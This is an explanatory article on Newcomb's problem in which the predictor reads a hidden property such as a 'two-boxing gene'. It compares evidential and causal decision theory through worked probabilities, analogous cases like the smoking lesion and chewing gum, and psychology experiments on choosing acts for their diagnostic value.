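# Newcomb's Problem When the Predictor Reads a Hidden Property: One Box or Two?

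## What is the problem, and what do the two decision theories say?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that bears on the outcome. The physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. You face two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both boxes (two-boxing), and you keep whatever is inside. A predictor with a good record examined you some time ago. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to one-box and left that box empty if it expected you to two-box. You know how the setup works but not what the predictor expected.

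| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each column. Yet people who one-box mostly leave with $1,000,000, while people who two-box mostly leave with $1,000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the essence of the puzzle is that an inferior act is correlated with a good state that it does not cause.

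In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) spells out the stipulations the story needs more fully than most. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. It fills the boxes before you begin to deliberate, and you then have ample time to think, so your thinking cannot change the contents. You care only about the money you get on this one occasion, and you value it in proportion to the amount. The people who face the choice do not all choose alike, since otherwise predicting them would be trivial.

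### A predictor that reads a gene

In 2015 the researcher Caspar Oesterheld described a version in which the predictor needs much less skill. A study has found that most people who two-box in problems of this kind have a certain gene, and that one-boxers lack it. The predictor looks only at your DNA. If you have the "two-boxing gene", it leaves the opaque box empty; otherwise, it puts in the million. Unlike a predictor that simulates you, it never models your reasoning.

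The philosopher David Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that Newcomb's problem doesn't require an actual prediction. It requires only that some "potentially predictive process" goes on, that your million depends on its result, and that your choice has no effect on that result. A machine could run the process without forming a belief about you. A DNA test qualifies as long as the gene really does go with two-boxing, so this version is still Newcomb's problem even though nobody in it predicts anything in the ordinary sense. Neal also allows the predictor to inspect a range of properties, and gives height, weight and head size as examples.

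The gene inclines people to two-box, in some way the story leaves unspecified, and it also affects the contents of the opaque box through the predictor's test. The predictor does little more than convert a gene into a sum of money, so one could drop it from the causal diagram and draw an arrow straight from the gene to the box. Your choice has no effect on the contents, though your payoff depends on both.

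The standard problem has the same structure. An earlier state of your mind or character leads to your choice, and the predictor examines that state to decide what goes in the opaque box. A hidden property is any trait that plays this role. It is fixed before the choice, you cannot directly observe it, and the predictor reads it. A carrier is someone who has the property that goes with two-boxing, and who therefore faces an empty opaque box. A person's status is whether they are a carrier.

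### A population of 1,000

Suppose 1,000 people have already faced the gene version of the problem, and half of them carried the gene.

| | Two-boxed | One-boxed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers (opaque box empty) | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Non-carriers (million in the opaque box) | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Now it is your turn, and you have no reason to think you differ from the others. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains it roughly in terms of betting, so that with a credence of 0.8 in a claim, you could pay up to $80 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true. Before you take your own choice into account, your credence that you are a carrier should be 0.5.

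A conditional probability takes the choice into account. The probability of X given Y, written P(X | Y), is the probability that both hold divided by the probability of Y. Of the 1,000 people, 500 two-boxed, and 450 of those were carriers. So P(carrier | two-box) is 0.45 / 0.5, or 0.9. Similarly, P(carrier | one-box) is 0.05 / 0.5, or 0.1.

A conditional probability measures evidence, and one event can be evidence for another without influencing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, you should raise your credence that the next will too, even though the first toss doesn't affect the second.

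The gene links two-boxing to the empty box as a common cause, a factor that produces both. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach defined this notion precisely in a posthumous 1956 book, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) sets out his conditions. Two events correlate positively when the probability that both occur is greater than the product of their separate probabilities. Here the probability of two-boxing and an empty box together is 0.45, while the product is 0.25. Neither causes the other, so a common cause must make each of them more probable. The gene raises the probability of two-boxing from 0.1 to 0.9 and that of an empty box from 0 to 1.

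Reichenbach also required that the correlation vanish once we hold the common cause fixed. Among the 500 carriers, the opaque box was empty for all 450 who two-boxed and all 50 who one-boxed, so the choice gives no information about the box. The same is true among non-carriers, who all had the million. Status therefore screens off the choice from the contents, meaning that once you know a person's status, their choice gives no further information about what is in the box. In the standard example, a drop in atmospheric pressure causes both a storm and a fall in a barometer's mercury. If you already know that the pressure has dropped, a broken barometer whose mercury stays put gives you no reason to expect fair weather.

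### Two ways to weigh the outcomes

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) both recommend the act with the highest expected utility. To calculate an act's expected utility, both multiply the value of each possible outcome by a probability and add up the results. They differ in which probability they use.

EDT weights each outcome by the probability of the state given the act:

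V(act) = sum over states of P(state | act) × value(act and state)

Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows why one might use probabilities conditional on the act. A student reasons that she should not study, because she would have more fun not studying whether she is going to pass or fail. Her mistake is to treat passing as equally likely whether or not she studies. Suppose she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Let passing be worth 1 with study and 5 without, and failing −8 with study and −2 without. Then studying has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected value of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study. The result is the same under CDT, because studying causes passing.

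In the running example, EDT's sums are these:

V(one-box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(two-box) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

They are also the average winnings of the 500 people who one-boxed and the 500 who two-boxed. Neal gets the same two figures for a standard predictor who is right 90% of the time, because the formula does not depend on how the predictor works. An agent who follows EDT takes one box.

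CDT weights each outcome by the plain probability of the state, with the states so chosen that the act cannot influence them:

U(act) = sum over states of P(state) × value(act and state)

Lewis called such states dependency hypotheses. Each is a full specification of how the things you care about do and do not depend causally on what you do now. Two of them matter here: that the opaque box holds a million whichever act you choose, and that it is empty whichever act you choose. With a credence of 0.5 in each, the sums come out differently:

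U(one-box) = 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000

U(two-box) = 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

The comparison does not depend on the figure of 0.5. If q is your credence that you are a carrier, one-boxing is worth (1 − q) × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. The difference is the same whether you are nearly sure the box is empty or nearly sure it is full.

This argument relies on dominance, which holds when one act does better than another in every state and the acts cannot influence which state is actual. The student's argument against studying looked like an appeal to dominance, but it failed because studying affects whether she passes. The argument for two-boxing avoids this flaw because your choice cannot change your genes or what is in the box. CDT therefore favours two-boxing whatever credence you give each state.

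*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026) uses causal diagrams to explain why CDT should leave the evidence an act provides out of its calculation. Its example is the smoking lesion, an older puzzle about a lesion that disposes people both to smoke and to get cancer. Each variable has an equation for what determines it. To work out the causal effect of an act, one deletes the equation for the act, sets the act by an imagined outside intervention, and leaves every other equation unchanged.

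In the running example, this cuts the path from gene to choice. If we made all 1,000 people two-box, 500 of them would still be carriers, and the same would be true if we made them all one-box. EDT's conditional probabilities describe people who chose with that path intact, so carriers are concentrated among the two-boxers. Statisticians call this confounding, and they take care not to treat such a correlation as an effect. The dispute is over whether an agent making a decision should take the same care.

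Philosophers have built CDT in other ways. Robert Stalnaker proposed using the probability of a conditional such as "if I were to one-box, the million would be there". Since your choice does not affect the contents, that probability equals the probability that the million is there, so this version also recommends two-boxing. All these versions need a notion of causal dependence, which EDT does not. Lewis, in *Causal decision theory*, granted that EDT was simple and elegant because it left causation out, but he rejected its advice.

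According to Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, on CDT you should do your best to improve the world you find yourself in, while on EDT you should give yourself good news about it. One-boxing would be excellent news, because it would indicate that you lack the gene, but it would also leave you $1,000 poorer than two-boxing.

### How strong must the link be?

The 90% figures are far stronger than the conflict needs. Write a for P(carrier | two-box) and b for P(carrier | one-box). EDT's two values become

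V(one-box) = (1 − b) × $1,000,000

V(two-box) = (1 − a) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

One-boxing has the higher value exactly when (a − b) × $1,000,000 exceeds $1,000, that is, when a − b exceeds 0.001. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing whenever the probability of being a carrier is more than 0.1 percentage points higher given two-boxing than given one-boxing.

If the predictor has the same accuracy R for both choices, then a is R and b is 1 − R. The condition becomes 2R − 1 > 0.001, or R above 50.05%. Lewis gave a more general rule that allows unequal accuracies and other prizes. The average of the two accuracies must exceed (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the small prize divided by that of the large one. If the large prize were $10,000 instead of $1 million, the required average accuracy would rise only to 55%.

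In the population of 1,000, a gene with a weak effect would be enough. If the gene had no effect, 250 carriers would two-box and 250 would one-box, and the same would be true of non-carriers. Now suppose one carrier switches to two-boxing and one non-carrier switches to one-boxing. Carriers then make up 251 of the 500 two-boxers and 249 of the 500 one-boxers, a difference of 0.004. That is four times what EDT requires, provided you are entitled to treat those frequencies as your own credences.

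Overall accuracy, however, can be a poor guide to what EDT recommends. Suppose all 1,000 people were carriers and 990 of them two-boxed. The predictor would leave every opaque box empty and be right 99% of the time. But one-boxers and two-boxers would be equally certain to be carriers, so the difference a − b would be zero and EDT, like CDT, would recommend taking both boxes. The philosopher Isaac Levi raised this objection to loose statements of the problem in 1975. Neal answers it by requiring the predictor to be equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers.

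EDT uses the proportions of two-boxers and one-boxers who carry the gene, which can differ from the proportion of carriers who two-box. In the running example, 90% of carriers two-box and 90% of two-boxers are carriers, but these figures match only because half the population carries the gene. If only 100 of the 1,000 people were carriers and the gene had the same effect, 90 carriers and 90 non-carriers would two-box. Half of two-boxers would then be carriers, compared with only 10 of the 820 one-boxers. EDT would still favour one-boxing, by about $988,000 to $501,000. A study that reported only how many carriers two-box would not be enough to calculate these payoffs, because they also depend on how common the gene is.

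Under EDT, one-boxing is better whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, but people's intuitions may not follow that threshold. Nozick thought the predictor had to be almost certain to be right, and presumed that at 60% accuracy everyone would take both boxes, even though EDT then values one box at $600,000 and two at $401,000. Neal, who favours two-boxing with predictors of this sort, thinks Nozick misjudged people and that many would one-box even at 60%.

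### What "hidden" requires

You know that the predictor tests for the gene, what it does with the result, and how carriers and non-carriers have chosen in the past, but you don't know whether you carry the gene. Suppose the predictor went by eye colour instead, and that brown-eyed people usually two-box. You could then look in a mirror and know what the opaque box held. You would learn nothing more about its contents from your choice, so a and b would be equal, and both theories would favour two-boxing.

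Neal's stricter requirement is that, given the act you choose, nothing else you know should change your credence that the predictor was right about you. The theories can still conflict under a much weaker condition. For EDT, your choice must still give you some evidence about whether you are a carrier after you account for everything else you know. Suppose a family history raises your initial credence that you are a carrier from 0.5 to 0.99, while the gene's effect on choice stays the same. One-boxing would then lower that credence to about 0.917, and two-boxing would raise it to about 0.999. The difference, roughly 0.08, is still about eighty times the threshold.

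Neal lists a current headache, having hated one's decision theory course, and an initial inclination towards one box while still deliberating among the things that should make no difference. The irrelevance of the inclination is the hardest to accept when the hidden property is a gene that affects choices, because such a gene presumably acts through what people want or find convincing.

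## Which older cases have the same structure, and what do people choose in them?

The two-boxing gene is a recent invention, but philosophers have used inherited traits to argue about Newcomb's problem since Nozick's 1969 paper, which introduced the problem in print and includes two such cases. Nozick used them to test the rule that one should rely on dominance only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and otherwise maximise expected utility using conditional probabilities. In Newcomb's problem this rule agrees with EDT and recommends one-boxing. Nozick rejected it because of what it implied in the genetic cases.

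### From the scholar's gene to the Calvinist's virtue

Nozick retold one of the cases in a letter that Martin Gardner printed in his 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. A man knows that either S or T is his father. S died in his thirties of a painful inherited disease, and any child of his will have it too. T did not carry the gene, which also brings a tendency toward scholarly and intellectual behavior. The man must choose between graduate school and professional baseball, and he would be somewhat happier as an academic whether or not he dies young. He reasons that going to graduate school would make it likely that S is his father, so he chooses baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild" and expected everyone to agree, since a choice of career cannot change who someone's father is. He had conceded in an endnote to the 1969 paper that the man's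 preference for academic life should already give him as much evidence about his father as the choice would.

The other case adds a gene to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. Nozick's players are brothers, and a "dominant action gene" inclines people to defect. Suppose the brothers either both have the gene or both lack it. If one brother defects, that is evidence that he has the gene, and so that his brother has it too and is inclined to defect.

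Here one brother's choice is uncertain evidence of whether both carry the gene, and carrying the gene is uncertain evidence of what the other will choose. In the population of 1,000, half carry the gene and 90% of people choose as their status would suggest. With those figures, if one brother defects, it is 90% likely that both are carriers, and so 82% likely that the other defects (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If he cooperates, the other is 18% likely to defect. The difference is 0.64, compared with 0.8 for the two-boxing gene. EDT still favours cooperating unless the gain from defecting is more than 64% of what the other brother's cooperation is worth.

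The best-known of these cases is the smoking lesion. It echoes the statistician Ronald Fisher's argument in the 1950s that a genetic common cause might explain why smokers get lung cancer. The case assumes, contrary to fact, that smoking doesn't cause cancer. *Realistic Newcomb Problems*, a blog post on a chapter of Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, gives a version in which a gene variant causes smoking and cancer by separate mechanisms. You would enjoy smoking a little, but avoiding cancer matters far more to you. EDT appears to imply that you shouldn't smoke. According to the post, almost everyone agrees that this is wrong, so the case became a standard objection to EDT.

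Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, describe a case with the same structure, in which King Solomon wants another man's wife. He has learned that kings are either charismatic or uncharismatic, depending on their genes and early childhood. Uncharismatic kings tend to act unjustly, and their subjects often overthrow them. Their sneaky and ignoble bearing causes the revolts, not their unjust acts. Solomon does not know which kind of king he is. Sending for the woman would be unjust, and therefore a sign that he will lose his throne, but it would not cause a revolt.

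In 2010 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replaced smoking with chewing gum, so that readers don't have to ignore what they know about the harm cigarettes do. In his version, one study shows that people who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who don't. A later study shows that most chewers have a gene called CGTA, and it gives separate death rates for people with and without the gene.

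| | Chew gum | Do not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| With CGTA | 89% die | 99% die |
| Without CGTA | 8% die | 11% die |

Chewing gum protects people both with and without the CGTA gene. Chewers die more often only because so many of them have the gene, a reversal that statisticians call Simpson's paradox. If 90% of chewers and 10% of abstainers had CGTA, about 81% of chewers and 20% of abstainers would die of an abscess. An EDT agent who went by those totals would refuse the gum even though it lowers their risk of death. Yudkowsky thought you should chew the gum, which his timeless decision theory also recommends.

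Calvinists believe that God settled long ago who will be saved, and they may take a virtuous life as a sign of being among the chosen. Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a collection of essays, points out that they then face a kind of Newcomb problem with each new temptation. Resisting is evidence that they are bound for heaven, but it cannot change whether they are. Gallow adds that the theology need not be true, because Calvinists believe it and so face the decision. Real people have faced this problem, unlike Solomon's. The sociologist Max Weber argued that anxious believers worked hard and lived austerely to find evidence of their own election. The believers he described were in effect one-boxing, though historians still dispute his account.

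The cases line up as follows.

| Case | Hidden property | In place of the $1,000 | In place of the $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-boxing gene | The gene | The transparent box's contents | The million itself |
| Scholar or athlete | The disease gene | The preferred career | Living past one's thirties |
| Two brothers | The shared gene | What defecting adds | The other brother's cooperation |
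| Smoking lesion | The lesion or gene | The pleasure of smoking | Not getting cancer |
| Solomon | Lack of charisma | The woman he wants | Keeping the throne |
| Chewing gum | CGTA | The protection gum gives | Escaping the gene's much higher risk |
| Calvinist | Not being chosen | The pleasure of sin | Heaven |

The older cases differ from the gene version of Newcomb's problem in some details. A carrier of the two-boxing gene always faces an empty opaque box, whereas 11% of gum chewers with CGTA survive. In the Calvinist case, the property and the prize are nearly the same thing, since being chosen means being bound for heaven. Only the gum story gives numbers. The other cases tell us that one thing matters a little and another far more, which is not enough to work out how large the difference between P(carrier | act) and P(carrier | other act) must be before EDT advises giving up the small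 benefit. In all the cases, though, a fixed trait produces both the tempting act and the bad outcome, and the act does no harm.

### Would you take one box and still chew the gum?

In *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems* (2015), Oesterheld compared his own case with Yudkowsky's and asked how they differed. Chewing gum corresponds to taking the transparent box as well, the CGTA gene to the two-boxing gene, and the abscess to missing the million. He presumed that most readers of LessWrong, the online forum where he posted the question, would one-box in his case. Yet the usual view there was that the smoking lesion refutes EDT. People who one-box in Oesterheld's case but chew gum in Yudkowsky's seem to be giving different answers to the same problem.

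The replies did not support his guess very well. Several readers said they would two-box, and one of them saw no inconsistency because they thought smoking was also right. Another would one-box and not smoke, and argued that everyone else had failed to notice that the cases were alike. Both positions are consistent. The gene version is a puzzle for people who one-box when a predictor has studied their minds but smoke when a lesion causes the cancer. It combines the boxes and money of Newcomb's problem with the biology of the smoking problem, so they have to decide which of these matters.

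Oesterheld suggested that in the medical cases, people tacitly assume the gene CGTA produces a craving, which a person who has read the studies could notice and override. They don't imagine that it could affect what someone thinks about decision theory. The two-boxing story includes no explanation of how its gene works. The gene might make the argument for two-boxing look convincing, in which case reading the study wouldn't help someone resist it. *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT*, another forum discussion, includes the same distinction: if the gene is correlated with the decision to smoke, and not merely with the desire, then a one-boxer should not smoke either.

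A variant from the replies to Oesterheld supports this explanation. Some people have a gene that makes them sneeze in bright light. The predictor gives you $1,000 if you do not sneeze when you look at a lamp and, separately, $1,000,000 if you have the gene. Sneezing is the equivalent of one-boxing, because it costs you $1,000 but is a sign that you have the gene and get the $1,000,000. The reader who proposed the variant thought that anyone able to hold back the sneeze clearly should. The predictor and the sums of money are the same as before, but the gene acts on a reflex, and one-boxing loses most of its appeal.

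The size of the stakes might explain the difference instead, since the amounts affect what people say they would choose. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Nozick varied the contents of the transparent box. When it holds only $1, many two-boxers are willing to leave it behind, and when it holds $900,000, many one-boxers take both boxes. EDT can explain why the one-boxers switch. By Lewis's formula, putting $900,000 in the transparent box raises the predictor accuracy that EDT requires for one-boxing from 50.05% to 95%, so EDT recommends two-boxing if the predictor is right 90% of the time. CDT has no comparable explanation for the two-boxers who switch, because taking both boxes still yields a dollar more.

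But the stakes don't seem to explain Oesterheld's puzzle. Most people would give up more than $1,000,000 to avoid lung cancer, and many of them probably value a cigarette at much less than $1,000. If large prizes and small sacrifices made people act on evidence, they should be more willing to give up smoking than the transparent box, but the reported intuitions are the reverse.

That leaves the word "predictor", which suggests someone who has studied you and whom you are trying to outwit, whereas a medical study suggests a table of averages. Lewis points out that the structure needs no actual prediction, but the word can still affect people's intuitions. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, an essay that defends acting on such evidence, accepts the contrast between a predictor and a study as a good point and then tries to remove it. A study also has forecasting power, which depends on how accurately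 it describes its subjects and how well they represent the people who will know about it when they act.

*Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* describes a case in which the hidden property is a gene and the stakes are medical, but a predictor is present. You face two buttons, A and B. People with one gene live to 100 on average, and people with another die of cancer at about 40. A predictor who is never wrong says that everyone who presses A has the long-lived gene and everyone who presses B has the other. The essay says that people who want to live longer would press A, and would even pay a lot to do so. If that is right, neither genes nor illness is enough to produce the usual verdict on smoking. The comparison is imperfect, though. Pressing A is free in the basic version, so CDT has no objection to it, and because the predictor is never wrong, no one with the cancer gene presses A. The evidence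 would have to come from people's willingness to pay, which the essay asserts without having asked anyone.

One reply to Oesterheld gave a subtler reason why the predictor might matter. In the gum story, nobody searched for a gene linked to chewing, so it is a coincidence that the gene that causes abscesses has that link. In the boxes story, the predictor presumably chose its gene because that gene is linked to two-boxing, so how people choose helps determine which gene it tests. On this view, readers one-box because they imagine a predictor that would have found whatever gene people like them have.

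In his 1974 letter, Nozick warned that a clear case cannot settle a difficult one merely because the two look alike, since whatever makes a case difficult may also be a reason to decide it differently. Anyone who argues from smoking to boxes, or from boxes to smoking, must therefore explain why one case is less clear without giving a reason to choose differently in it. For example, a gene that produces only a craving explains why smoking seems clearly permissible, but it fails this test because it also changes how much evidence the act provides.

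### What readers and philosophers answer

Far more people have given an opinion on the standard problem than on the genetic cases. Nozick reported in Gardner's column that, of the first 148 letters to *Scientific American* that tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both, so 71% of those who took a side were one-boxers. Of the rest, 13 called the conditions impossible or inconsistent, five recommended cheating, and four held that the predictor could not exist. Professional philosophers leaned towards two boxes in a 2020 survey cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, with 39.0% choosing both and 31.2% choosing one.

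The letter writers chose themselves, so their proportions are weak evidence about the public, but their reasons may be more useful. Some said their choice depended on when the predictor made its prediction. They would try to settle on one box if it acted after they had begun to consider the problem, so that it could detect this, but they would take both if it acted before they had heard of the problem, because their deliberation could not have affected the prediction. A person's genes are fixed long before they hear of Newcomb's problem, so by their own account these writers would take both boxes if the predictor used a DNA test, and would still try to settle on one box if it watched them think.

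These sources give no comparable count for the smoking lesion. "Almost everyone" is a philosopher's impression of what other people think, and those people mostly encountered the case as an objection to EDT. Experiments come closer to showing what people do when their own act is a sign of something they care about.

### Arms in cold water

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether people choose acts that indicate a good outcome but do not cause it. In their first experiment, 38 undergraduates held a forearm in circulating cold water for as long as they could bear it, exercised, and then repeated the cold-water test. The students believed that the research concerned "psychological and medical aspects of athletics", according to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023). Between the two trials, the experimenters told them that people have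 one of two types of heart, and that those with the healthier type tend to live longer. They told some students that greater tolerance of cold after exercise was a sign of a healthy heart, and told others that lower tolerance was.

The students tended to change in whichever direction they believed was healthy. The type of heart is the hidden property, and a long life takes the place of the million. The small sacrifice is the discomfort of keeping an arm in the water, or the effort of taking it out sooner than necessary. The effect of exercise on tolerance cannot explain why the groups moved in opposite directions, because the experimenters reversed the meaning of the sign for some students.

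According to Dinámicas Grupales, a website on group psychology, nine students admitted trying to influence the result and most denied it. About 60% of the deniers believed that they had the healthier heart, against about 20% of those who admitted trying. The comparison is fragile, since 20% of nine is only about two people. The difference does make sense, though, because someone who knows that they kept their arm in the water to look healthy has an explanation for the result that has nothing to do with their heart, so the result no longer reassures them.

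This makes the experiment an awkward model for one-boxing. An EDT agent in Newcomb's problem knowingly takes one box for the sake of the evidence and expects that evidence to remain good, whereas the students seem to have needed to hide their reason from themselves. The experiment does show that the desire for favourable signs exists outside philosophy and can change behaviour even when the change causes some pain.

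In a second experiment, Quattrone and Tversky gave students one of two theories about an election. In one, the result depended on how many of each party's supporters turned out, so a student's own decision to vote would suggest that like-minded people were voting too. In the other, the result depended on voters who belonged to neither party, so the student's decision would not suggest this. More students said they would vote under the first theory, although a single vote had the same causal effect under both. Gallow uses elections as an everyday example of Newcomb's problem for the same reason.

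Later studies looked more closely at the denial. In one experiment, women changed how much pain they tolerated when this was supposed to indicate the future quality of their skin, but their ratings of their own effort went in the opposite direction. *Effort denial in self-deception*, which reports the experiment, proposes that people divide their belief between having chosen the act freely and having been moved by something outside their conscious control, and can shift weight towards whichever suits them. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, suggest instead that one mental mechanism selects acts and another draws conclusions from them, much as it would from somebody else's behaviour. Under both explanations, a person can produce a sign and then read it as if they had merely observed it.

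Psychologists disagree about how literally to take the idea of deceiving oneself. In *Real Self-Deception*, Mele (1998) names the cold-water paper among the works that model self-deception on one person deceiving another, and argues against that model. This dispute affects how to interpret the students' denials, but not the finding that they shifted towards the healthy sign.

### Boxes in the laboratory

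Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tested something close to Newcomb's problem in *Thinking Through Uncertainty* (1992). After playing other games, 40 Princeton students learned that a computer program had analysed their earlier choices and predicted their next one. One box held 20 points, and the other held either 250 points or nothing. The students could exchange points for money. They also read that 92% of people who had taken only the uncertain box had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who had taken both. Of the 40 students, 65% took only the uncertain box and 35% took both.

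On those figures, one-boxing is worth 230 points under EDT and two-boxing 62.5, so the majority chose as EDT recommends. The program is also more like a gene test than a being that simulates you, because it predicts from a pattern in past behaviour. *Realistic Newcomb Problems* suggests that the students arguably believed in the program, but notes that Ahmed disagrees. The same post describes a set-up that might be more convincing. You swallow a pill that blocks new memories for a few minutes, and then choose between boxes that hold money for your favourite charity. The experimenter tells you that you faced the same choice yesterday, and that yesterday's choice determined what is in the opaque box today.

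Shafir and Tversky thought that the one-boxers were not following EDT, but that people often fail to reason through each possibility when they do not know which one is actual. Their evidence came from prisoner's dilemmas that students played in the same research. Only 3% of players cooperated when they knew that the other had defected, and 16% when they knew that the other had cooperated, but 37% cooperated when they did not know. A player who would defect in either case has no obvious reason to cooperate when the other's choice is unknown. Shafir and Tversky called the underlying attitude "quasi-magical thinking", which means acting as if one could influence what is already settled.

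EDT predicts much the same pattern, however. While the other player's move is unknown, your cooperation is evidence that somebody like you has cooperated too. Once you know the move, your choice tells you nothing more about it, so an EDT agent defects. We therefore can't tell from the numbers alone whether people lose track of an argument or cooperate only while their choice is evidence of the other player's move.

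Other experiments suggest that people do separate causes from signs when the story makes the causal structure plain. York Hagmayer and Steven Sloman reported several in *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions* (2009). In one scenario, 82 of 100 men who help with household chores are in good health, compared with 32 of 100 who do not, and a friend asks whether he should start helping to become healthier. Some participants read that chores provide exercise, while others read that a common cause, the men's attitudes, leads them both to do chores and to look after themselves. Participants who read about the common cause were much less inclined to recommend chores, although the correlation was identical. They treated the friend's choice as an outside intervention, as CDT's causal diagrams do, so they discounted the correlation.

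Most of Shafir and Tversky's participants one-boxed, while Hagmayer and Sloman's mostly reasoned as two-boxers would. *Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer, 2010) offers a way to reconcile such results. In its four experiments, participants tracked dots on a screen as fast as they could, having heard that speed indicated either above-average or below-average intelligence. They shifted their performance towards the flattering sign when the feedback on their speed was vague, but not when it was precise. Sloman and colleagues concluded that people need some imprecision to regard their own deliberate act as an observation about themselves.

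A vague mechanism might also matter in Oesterheld's puzzle, though none of these experiments tested this. The chores scenario states how the common cause works, and readers of the smoking story can easily assume that it works through a craving. The scenarios with the two-boxing gene and the program that analyses past choices don't specify a mechanism. If this vagueness lets people read their own choice as a sign, more of them should one-box in those two scenarios. An experiment could test this by giving people the gene version with and without an account of how the gene affects choice, while keeping the payoffs and frequencies constant.

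Even a clear experimental result would not settle which choice is rational. Tversky told the Stanford University News Service that it was not rational to try to influence a diagnosis in this way, but that judgement relies on a causal standard that the cold-water experiment did not test. Nor do the 65% who one-boxed show that EDT is right, since most people can be wrong about what is rational. The experiments bear more directly on the use of intuitions as evidence. If people approve of smoking only because they imagine a craving that they could notice, their approval is little evidence about a gene whose workings nobody can detect. And if they one-box only because the word "predictor" makes them feel watched, they have no reason to one-box in the gene version.

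## What are the arguments for taking both boxes and for taking one?

The main argument for two-boxing is dominance. The opaque box is already full or empty when you choose, and either way you get $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

Gallow retells the problem in a way that makes one-boxing look stranger. An evil genius gives you a sealed envelope containing a cheque, which is yours to keep, and you must decide whether to give her £1,000. Years ago she predicted your decision, and she wrote the cheque for £1,000,000 if she expected you to pay and for £1,000 if she didn't. The incentives are almost the same as with the boxes, but one-boxing now means paying her £1,000 when you already hold the cheque.

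Evidentialists, who follow EDT, accept that taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more than taking one, whatever is in the other box. They disagree with causalists, who follow CDT, about which probabilities to use. In a passage that Neal quotes, Lewis called it essential to use your unconditional credences in the dependency hypotheses, which are your credences before you take your own act into account. If you put credences conditional on the act into CDT's formula instead, you get EDT's formula. Your act can't influence whether you are a carrier, so the substitution adds only the evidence that the act would give you about whether you are one.

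In the running example, two-boxing would raise your credence that you are a carrier from 0.5 to 0.9, and one-boxing would lower it to 0.1. With a million dollars at stake, this news lowers the value of two-boxing by $400,000, from CDT's $501,000 to EDT's $101,000, and raises the value of one-boxing by $400,000, from CDT's $500,000 to EDT's $900,000. Lewis objected that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news" about things you can't control. But evidentialists deny that the policy is irrational, so causalists need an argument from premises both sides accept.

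### A friend who has looked inside

Suppose a friend who wants you to leave with as much money as possible has looked inside the opaque box. Whether she saw the million or nothing, she hopes you will take both boxes. She can't speak to you, but you know what she would advise, and it seems foolish to ignore someone who shares your aims and knows more than you do. In an early version, published in Scientific American (1974), the far side of the box is transparent and someone has been staring through it for a week.

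Wolfgang Schwarz defends this argument in *Preference Reflection*, a blog post on Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. He bases it on the general principle that if you would prefer one act to another given every possible answer to some question, you should prefer it now. Evidentialists agree that you should two-box whether you learn that you are a carrier or that you aren't, because once you know your status, your choice is no longer evidence about it. Yet they recommend one-boxing while you don't know, so EDT violates the principle.

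Schwarz supports the principle with a case about planning. Suppose you register a choice, hear the answer, and may then switch for a small fee. Someone who violates the principle will most want to register the first choice and keep it. But they can't carry out this plan, because they will pay to switch whatever answer they hear.

There is also a narrower principle that if you know one act is better in light of all the facts, you should prefer it, even if you don't know the facts that make it better. In *Why Take Both Boxes?* (2018), Jack Spencer and Ian Wells reject the general rule behind the dominance argument and offer counterexamples to it, so they need a principle like this. They still favour two-boxing and think their own argument for it is better. Ahmed rejects the narrower principle because he denies that any act is best in this objective sense.

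Ahmed answers the friend argument with a case in which the friend's advice seems bad. You have a battle tomorrow and can spend your money on either armour or drink. Armour would greatly improve your chances of survival, which you care about much more than drinking, so you should buy it. Suppose a time traveller knows whether you will survive. If you are going to die, the armour is a waste of money, and if you are going to live, you don't need it. Ahmed argues that you would prefer the drink whatever the time traveller told you, but it would be absurd to conclude that you should buy the drink now.

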